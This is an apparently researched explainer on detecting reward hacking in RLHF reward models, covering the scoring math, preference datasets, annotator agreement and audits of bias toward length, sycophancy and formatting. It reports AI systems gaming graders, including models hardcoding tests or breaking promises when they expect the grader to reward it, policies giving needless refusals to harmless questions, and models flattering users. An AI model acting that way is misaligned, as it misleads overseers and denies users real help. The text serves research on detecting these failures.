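# Detecting reward hacking in reward models trained on human preferences

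## Reward models, human preferences and what counts as reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single numerical score to a language model's response. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets developers train for qualities such as helpfulness that nobody can write down as a formula. But the score is only a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not improve, or that harm, the quality it is meant to measure. It is hard to detect mainly because developers have no complete measure of that quality to check the score against.

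### The training pipeline

Most later work follows a recipe from OpenAI, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers written by the contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The team split these rankings into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and trained a reward model on them. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, in which the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language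 model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained at this stage is called the policy, and the fine-tuned model it starts from is called the reference model.

A survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes a real preference pair. Someone asks who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma, which is out of date. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, presumably because it was right. But that answer is also much longer and more hedged, and the label records only which response won. The reward model has to learn from thousands of such pairs which differences mattered, and it can learn the wrong ones. A spurious feature is a property, sometimes length or flattery,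 that predicts people's choices but isn't what they value.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

A score gap of 0 means a predicted even split. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored response should win 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, of the time, and with a gap of 2 it should win 88% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log P over all the pairs. This value is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly by 1 point and 1.31 for a pair that it orders wrongly by 1 point, so training adjusts the model mostly in response to its errors.

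The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A raw score of 4.2 therefore means little by itself, and raw scores from two reward models aren't directly comparable because their zeros differ. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by hand, shifting the scores so that their contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. The contractors also disagreed with each other, giving the same verdict on 72.6% of comparisons, so a single mismatch between a score and a human label is weak evidence of anything.

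Reinforcement learning on the score alone can push the policy towards text unlike anything in the preference pairs, which is where the scores deserve least trust. The usual brake is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts with this reward:

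R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 points. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which researchers use to measure how far a policy has drifted from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps responses close to those in the reward model's training data. The penalty does not correct the score that the reward model assigns to a response.

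### What hacking looks like, and how to define it

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows several models' replies to a person who is thinking of getting a chinchilla and wants some information. The reference model describes the animal's habits and diet. After reinforcement learning against a standard reward model, the policy refuses, cites ethical principles and the rule of law, and then repeats itself about reaching out for support. It gives nearly the same refusal to questions about imported cars and feeding wild deer. A policy trained with a KL penalty answers the chinchilla question. The preference data included a set about avoiding harm, so the reward model plausibly learned to score cautious language highly whatever the question. Repetition alone cannot mark a response as hacked, because the reference model's answer also gives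 most of its text twice.

The clearest sign of reward hacking over a training run is that the proxy reward (the reward model's score) keeps rising while true preference falls. Stiennon and colleagues found this pattern with human judges. Light optimisation improved a model's summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, a stage known as overoptimisation.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans only the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions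 at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable by this standard. Because the definition covers only whether hacking is possible, it cannot be used to tell whether a particular training run has gone wrong.

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is more useful for judging training runs. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. Without that condition, the true reward with its sign flipped would count as a hacked proxy, even though it was never a sensible proxy. The definition also requires the optimised policy to end with lower true reward than the base policy, since a mediocre result is not obviously a hack. Their language-model experiment used a larger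 reward model as the true reward, and the base policy scored 16.37 on it. Training on the proxy lowered the score to 9.16 without any penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty at the best strength they tried.

Suppose true quality rises well above the reference model's, then falls halfway back while the proxy reward keeps rising. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count this as hacking, because quality is still above the threshold. Someone deciding when to stop training would still want to know about the decline, so a broader definition suits detection better: any gain in proxy reward without a gain in the quality it is meant to measure.

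Every version of the definition refers to a true preference that nobody observes directly, partly because human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note that accurate estimates take a large number of human labels, especially when the effects are small. They replace the human labellers with a gold reward model, a second reward model whose scores are treated as the truth during the experiment and which can score any number of responses. Ordinary training has no gold score. Miao and colleagues had none for their main experiments, so they used GPT-4's judgements instead.

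Even with an unlimited budget, labels would record only what particular people chose under particular instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe their models as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The labellers had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had meant, and labellers can also overlook mistakes. Any measurement of true preference is therefore another proxy, hopefully a better one, and a detector's result can be no more reliable than the measurement it depends on.

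### Four things a detector may flag

A claim to have detected reward hacking may be about the preference data, the reward model, a single response or a whole training run, and each kind of claim requires different evidence.

Suppose an audit of the preference data shows that annotators usually chose the more cautious response, even for harmless prompts. Training on those pairs would push a reward model toward scoring caution highly, though a given model may not end up doing so. Even if it does, this may not be a flaw, because people may value caution.

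Testing a reward model directly can show whether its score responds to a feature. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy could exploit this flaw, but the result does not show that any policy has done so, and a policy under a strong KL penalty may never produce the responses for which the flaw matters.

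The evidence that a single response is a reward hack usually comes from its text. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of known patterns (excessive caution, off-target answers, verbose or repetitive text) and had it label responses accordingly. A match shows only that the response looks like a hack. Confirming that it is one also requires the proxy score, to show that the response scored higher than better alternatives would have, and the reference model's answer to the same prompt, to show that the training caused the behaviour.

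Judging a training run means judging the policy's responses as a population. Miao and colleagues also track the share of responses that lie unusually far from the reference model's responses in their reward model's internal representation. They set the cut-off so that about 1% of ordinary responses would cross it by chance if their statistical assumptions hold. A jump in that share shows that the policy's output has changed, but showing that it has become worse requires a separate measure of quality. Quality can also fall without a jump, if every response gets slightly worse but none looks unusual.

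If outputs get worse as a policy is optimized further against a reward model, the decline alone does not show what is wrong with the reward model. The preference data may be sound. Stiennon and colleagues attribute their reward model's imperfections to its limited capacity and to the small amount of comparison data it was trained on, which came from a narrow range of summaries.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

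Reward hacking is unintended behaviour that scores highly, whereas reward-seeking is a motive: the model represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In the post *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of each combination. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking without seeking, because the program controlling it has no concept of reward. A coding model that considers hardcoding the answers to its tests, but refrains because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking without hacking. If it hardcodes them because it expects the grader to reward that, it is doing both. A model that just solves the task is doing neither. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly uses "reward hacking" to mean rote habits, such as hardcoding the answer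 to a faulty test case.

Reward-seeking needs its own kind of test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents about its grader, then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. They used OpenAI's o3 at intermediate stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

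The distinction limits what each kind of detector can find. A model can produce the chinchilla refusal without thinking about reward, so a monitor that searches its reasoning for mentions of graders could miss it. But a reward-seeking model that expects scrutiny may give responses that contain nothing to flag. Reward hacking and reward-seeking still seem to be connected. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

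### Measuring a detector

Imagine 1,000 responses, 50 of them hacks, and a detector that flags 135.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are hacks (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of hacks that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are hacks (40 of 135, or 30%). Although the detector flags 80% of hacks and only 10% of clean cases, 70% of the cases it flags are clean.

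Precision depends on the base rate of hacks. The same detector, given 500 hacks and 500 clean responses of the same kinds, should flag 400 of the hacks and 50 of the clean responses, for a precision of 89%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a training run where hacks are rare.

Many detectors give each case a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector scores a random hack above a random clean case, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table allows 47,500 pairings of a hack with a clean response. If the detector gives only a yes or a no, it orders 34,200 of them correctly and ties on 12,350, for an AUROC of 0.85. The balanced test set would also give 0.85,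 because the AUROC doesn't depend on how common hacks are. It is therefore convenient for comparing detectors, but it can't predict how many alarms will be false.

Test cases must also be counted in the units the method is meant to flag, whether responses or training runs. A thousand responses from one training run give 1,000 test cases, though not independent ones, for a detector of hacked responses, but only one for a method that flags runs.

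## The preference datasets used as test material

Researchers who study reward hacking mostly reuse a few public preference datasets, either to train the reward model that a policy then exploits or to look for flaws in the preference labels. A detector's test results therefore depend on who labeled the data, how carefully they did it, and how good the responses they compared were.

### Who chose, and between what

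HH-RLHF (HH stands for helpful and harmless) comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the company's models and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpful half, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the response they rejected is treated as the better one in training. Anthropic let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and vetted them on the quality of their conversations rather than their choices. When it first vetted them, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

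The TL;DR dataset ("too long; didn't read") records labellers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The people who wrote the posts also wrote some of the summaries, and models generated the rest. Stiennon and colleagues managed the labellers closely, training them on shared examples, answering their questions in a chat room and dismissing the weakest performers.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) combines human preferences with simulated ones. Sixteen crowdworkers compared pairs of responses from one small model, and language models labelled responses to the same prompts. The simulation used 13 annotators with different prompts and randomly flipped a quarter of their choices to imitate human inconsistency.

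*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Peking University, is mostly about harmful requests. Annotators ranked each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They saw GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis while judging, so the labels partly reflect GPT-4's judgements.

GPT-4 made all the preference judgments in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It scored four responses to each prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and these scores determine which response is preferred in each pair. GPT-4 also wrote some of the responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses, so some preferences may reflect GPT-4's style more than quality.

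Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used human annotators for their HelpSteer series. The first dataset, HelpSteer (2023), introduced training and entry tests for annotators. HelpSteer2-Preference contains 9,125 pairs, each with three to five independent votes. HelpSteer3-Preference added annotators who specialize in science, programming and languages other than English.

Public chatbot arenas are websites where visitors type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. They follow no common guidelines. MT-Bench has fewer human votes, collected under more controlled conditions. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) describes MT-Bench's voters as mainly graduate students with expertise in the relevant subjects.

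| Dataset | Who chose | Who wrote the responses | Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | 118,000 helpful, 44,000 harmless | Bai and colleagues |
| TL;DR | Trained contractors | Reddit users and GPT-3-style models | 64,832 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm | Crowdworkers; separately, language models | A fine-tuned LLaMA 7B | About 10,000 | *AlpacaFarm* |
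| PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators with GPT-4's advice | Three fine-tuned Llama models | 166,800 | Ji and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 17 models, including GPT-4 | 340,025 | Cui and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Trained annotators and specialists | 17 models popular in August 2024 | 40,476 | Wang and colleagues |
| MT-Bench votes | Mainly graduate students | Six models, including GPT-4 | About 3,300 | Hauptvogel and colleagues |

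### How often people agree

When two of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers compared the same pair of summaries, they agreed 72% of the time. Labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other on 73% of one subset, but on about 95% of the cases they had discussed. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from details that one reader missed, although discussion can also make people conform. The labellers who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did, and a separate group who had produced none of that data agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

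Agreement is lower in the dialogue and safety datasets. In a check of some 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report 84% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. This figure probably overstates how often independent readers would make the same choice, because it comes from quality inspections and the annotators could see GPT-4's recommendations.

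Labellers can also agree with each other and still judge something other than what the researchers intended. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers picked the same one of four summaries about 60% of the time, but matched their hired labellers only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that the project's models produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. A detector validated against those labellers would have missed this difference in judgment.

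Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be when each test pair has one person's label. The best possible model always backs the response that most people would choose. For each pair, let m be the gap between the two responses' vote shares, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. If annotators vote independently:

agreement between two people, a = (1 + average of m²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + average of m) / 2

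Because m lies between 0 and 1, the best accuracy must fall between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For TL;DR, where a is 0.72, the range is 72% to 83%. The upper figure applies if people split about 83 to 17 on every pair, and the lower one if 44% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that TL;DR contains both unanimous and evenly split pairs: annotators split 11 to 11 on one comparison and all agreed on another.

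If Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with each other as often as they agreed with the researchers, the same formula would put the ceiling for HH-RLHF between 63% and 75%. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found that an open reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave the higher score to the response humans rejected in 26% of the dataset's pairs, which they attribute partly to noisy labels. An error rate of that size may be close to the lowest these labels allow, so it isn't by itself evidence of a hackable flaw.

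Collecting more votes per pair helps but is expensive. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Measuring how divided people are takes many more votes. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating the split on an evenly divided pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 votes (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96.04, rounded up). The open datasets they discuss usually have one vote per pair.

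The consistency of the labels can determine whether there is any overoptimisation to detect. In AlpacaFarm's experiments, policies trained on human choices or on the deliberately noisy simulated choices improved and then got worse as optimisation continued. Policies trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not show this decline. Those labels matched human choices about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but they were much more consistent from one to the next. A detection study that uses clean model-written labels may therefore find less hacking than it would with human labels.

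### No labels for hacking

A preference pair records which response the annotator preferred, but not why. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to score links highly, and a policy that invented links would then be hacking the reward model. The dataset may label a response with an invented link only as "chosen". The annotation rules don't fully explain the labels either. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that neither HH-RLHF nor PKU-SafeRLHF comes with a complete list of the principles behind its labels.

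The "chosen" response in a preference pair can still be unsafe. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, both responses to a request for help breaking into a government database recommend deceptive emails. The annotators marked both as unsafe but still had to rank one as less harmful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check the labels and found that 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, while 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF were safe. The HH-RLHF figure is partly expected, because many of the pairs compare helpfulness on ordinary requests, where both responses should be safe. Even so, treating "rejected" as equivalent to "harmful" or "hacked" would mislabel most of that data.

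Better annotation would not fill this gap, because whether a response is a hack depends on the reward model it exploits, and annotators usually choose between responses before that reward model exists. TL;DR comes closest to an exception, because Stiennon and colleagues kept sending their labellers summaries from newly trained policies. The training data for their last reward models include 981 comparisons between a human-written summary and one from a policy with a KL divergence of 3.8 from the reference model. Another 215 involve a policy at 9.4, and 208 involve a policy at 19.0. These comparisons show how people judged text that had been optimised to different degrees, but they don't identify which summaries scored highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

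Detection studies therefore have to add their own labels for reward hacking, as Miao and colleagues did with GPT-4. Others use a gold reward model to detect when quality falls, or plant a known flaw and look for responses that exploit it. A planted flaw gives the most certain labels, though it may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

### Old responses and the harmless half

The responses in HH-RLHF come from models that Anthropic ran in 2022 or earlier. Cui and colleagues report that responses in the helpful half average 95 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 305 in UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset's prompts as simple and its response models as weak by the standards of May 2025. Researchers still use it with much newer policies. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses HH-RLHF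 with Qwen3-8B-Base, which was released three years after the dataset.

A newer policy can write longer and more polished answers than any the reward model saw in training, and there is evidence that reward models judge such answers less accurately. Bai and colleagues' final preference model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy for responses from their first model, 70% for responses that an earlier preference model had selected as the best of several, and 67% for responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning, even though it had trained on all three kinds. Reward models can also misjudge text unlike their training data. In one test, Anthropic's preference models strongly preferred a fluent, inaccurate account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written the inaccurate answer, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the models preferred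 it because they had trained only on model-written responses.

When a current policy hacks a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the age of the data may be part of the cause. A detector that succeeds here may be flagging text only because it is newer than the training data, and it would then raise false alarms on good responses.

The harmless half is easier to hack. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The refusal to discuss chinchillas in Miao and colleagues' experiments looks like the same problem. Bai and colleagues concluded that their policies were over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the scores in the preference data, while helpfulness scores were still within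 the usual range.

Bai and colleagues trace this to the way they collected the data. A response such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a hostile prompt, and a model can learn to give it by doing little more than recognising which prompts are harmful. A better response might explain the problem with the request and try to talk the person out of it. But the crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so conversations moved in a worse direction and the data contained little guidance on what an excellent reply looks like.

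The sources of the responses made this worse. About 42,000 of the 44,000 harmless comparisons used only Anthropic's initial model, and none used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The helpful half had 52,000 comparisons involving selected responses and another 22,000 involving trained policies, so its reward model got far more training in distinguishing good responses from better ones. Training on a larger share of helpful prompts partly fixed the over-caution.

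The harmless half is useful for a detection study because it reliably produces hacks, but these tend to be repetitive refusals, which are easy to spot. A detector that catches them may do much worse on the helpful half, where a hack could be a confident answer with an invented source.

### Reasons and repeated votes

Unlike HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3-Preference includes a reason of one or two sentences from each annotator and three to five independent votes on each pair. Annotators rated their preference on a six-point scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, so the habits of a few prolific workers should matter less than in HH-RLHF.

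Annotators' written reasons can help an auditor separate a spurious feature from one that people value. Suppose annotators usually chose the longer answer. If their reasons mention a missing step that the longer answer supplied, length was probably a side effect of quality. If they praise accuracy but the longer answers are no more accurate, a reward model trained on the choices may learn to reward length alone. People don't always know why they prefer something, so the auditor still needs to check their reasons against the answers.

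Repeated votes on the same pair can show where a reward model is more confident than people are. A large score gap on a pair that annotators disagreed about suggests that the model is relying on something they did not all value. But three votes give only a rough estimate of disagreement, since three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time even when people are evenly divided on a pair.

Wang and colleagues' filtering makes annotators appear to agree more than they did. They kept the three closest votes on each pair, dropped the others as outliers, and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must agree, so this procedure can hide a 3–2 split. The reported agreement is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but it covers only the votes they kept. The discarded votes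 could be more useful for detecting reward hacking, because a spurious feature can most easily decide the outcome when people see little difference in quality.

The companies that supplied the annotators may also have affected the labels. One company's annotators labelled the general, science and programming pairs, and their labels cluster around a clear preference for one response. The multilingual pairs were labelled by another company's annotators, whose labels cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. A reward model trained on preference strengths could therefore learn one company's labelling habits along with the quality of the responses.

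## Audits of reward models on fixed preference pairs

An auditor can test a reward model before anyone trains a policy on it, using only existing preference pairs. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the auditor checks how often the response the human chose scores higher and which features raise the score.

### SEAL: which features raise the score

Revel and colleagues built their method, SEAL, around HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs and a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. GPT-4 Turbo first read each dialogue and marked 19 features as present or absent. Two of these were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the team calls spoiler features, were properties the reward model might have picked up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The reward model then scored every dialogue, and the team fitted a linear regression:

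r(t) = α + Σ βₖ fₖ(t) + error

Here fₖ(t) is 1 if text t has feature k and 0 otherwise, and α is a separate constant for each prompt that absorbs whatever the two responses have in common. The coefficient βₖ, called the feature imprint, is the number of points that feature k adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same.

The imprint for harmlessness was 2.09 points. If OpenAssistant used the usual Bradley-Terry loss, a gap that size corresponds to a predicted 89% chance of winning the comparison. The imprint for eloquence was 0.81 points, which corresponds to a 69% chance under the same assumption.

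Those numbers don't show where the reward model's preferences came from, so Revel and colleagues ran the same regression on an earlier OpenAssistant model that had not yet been trained on HH-RLHF. Its imprints were −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. Training on HH-RLHF therefore made the model reward harmlessness and reduced an existing bonus for eloquence. An audit of only the final model might have attributed the eloquence bonus to HH-RLHF.

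The team also treated each pair's two scores as a vector and measured the angle between the vector from before training and the one from after. This angle is harder to interpret because it can change when the same constant is added to all of a reward model's scores, even though the model's preferences stay the same.

SEAL's other main measure, alignment resistance, gives the 26% of HH-RLHF pairs that the final model orders against the human choice. For the earlier model the figure was 43%. (The abstract ties the 26% to pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human, but the results count all pairs.) Comparing the two reward models pair by pair gives four groups:

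| Earlier model's ordering | Final model's ordering | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

The agreement rates in the last column must cover only the 27% of pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response. Its labels favoured neither response in the other 73%, so it could not have agreed with the human on 70% of all pairs, which is the column's average.

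Among those pairs, GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the human about two-thirds of the time when both reward models had the order wrong. This fits Revel and colleagues' view that noisy labels cause many of the errors, and their manual checks found many pairs that were hard to tell apart. But two language models can share a bias, such as one towards polished writing, so their agreement doesn't prove that the human chose badly. The feature labels are also imperfect, since some changed when a different language model did the labelling.

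### Length

Length is the easiest feature to audit, since measuring it takes no judgement. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to factual questions, and Stack uses upvotes on technical questions. RLCD is synthetic. A model is told to write a good reply and a bad one, and the reply meant to be good is labelled as preferred. The team trained a reward model on each dataset, had it score eight responses to each prompt, and correlated the scores with length.

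| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers but produced the reward model that depended most on length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two responses' scores on each training pair over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer response usually scored higher, even when the human had chosen the shorter one. The reward model seems to have learned mainly from a small set of easy pairs in which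 length happened to match the human choice, which a dataset-wide figure such as 55.7% does not show.

Balancing a preference dataset by length means discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, so a dataset can pass a length audit and still produce a reward model that favours long answers.

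### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used logistic regression to predict the human choices themselves from features of the responses. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpful half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They coded each feature +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if neither did.

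A regression on 23 rough features predicted 71.3% of unseen pairs correctly, nearly as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, which reached about 72%. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

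The same team tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Much of that may be a preference for detail, because corrections that explained the mistake usually outscored the agreeing answer. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were close to a worst case, since the team chose the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each, using a related preference model.

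Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, and Sharma and colleagues' regression doesn't separate the two cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, do separate them. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92% of 398 test items. The team then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

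| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. In HH-RLHF, agreeing with the user helps a response much more when the user is right about a fact than when the user is wrong about a moral question. In Chatbot Arena, agreeing helps most when the user is wrong about a moral question. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena look similar in the first row of the table, but only Chatbot Arena looks worrying in the third.

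Even data like HH-RLHF carries some risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, the preferred responses may be right to agree with them, but a reward model trained on that data may still learn that agreement is good in general.

### Bold text, lists, emoji and links

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted how often formatting appeared in preferred and rejected responses. In Chatbot Arena votes, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%. The gap for bold text was larger in GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, where 42.8% of preferred responses and 16.8% of rejected ones had bold text. People showed almost no preference for emoji or links.

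The team then made 200 pairs for each kind of formatting by removing it from a response and leaving the rest alone, a simple form of rewriting test. A judge indifferent to formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo and three open reward models chose it this often:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
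| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX with further training meant to remove several known biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

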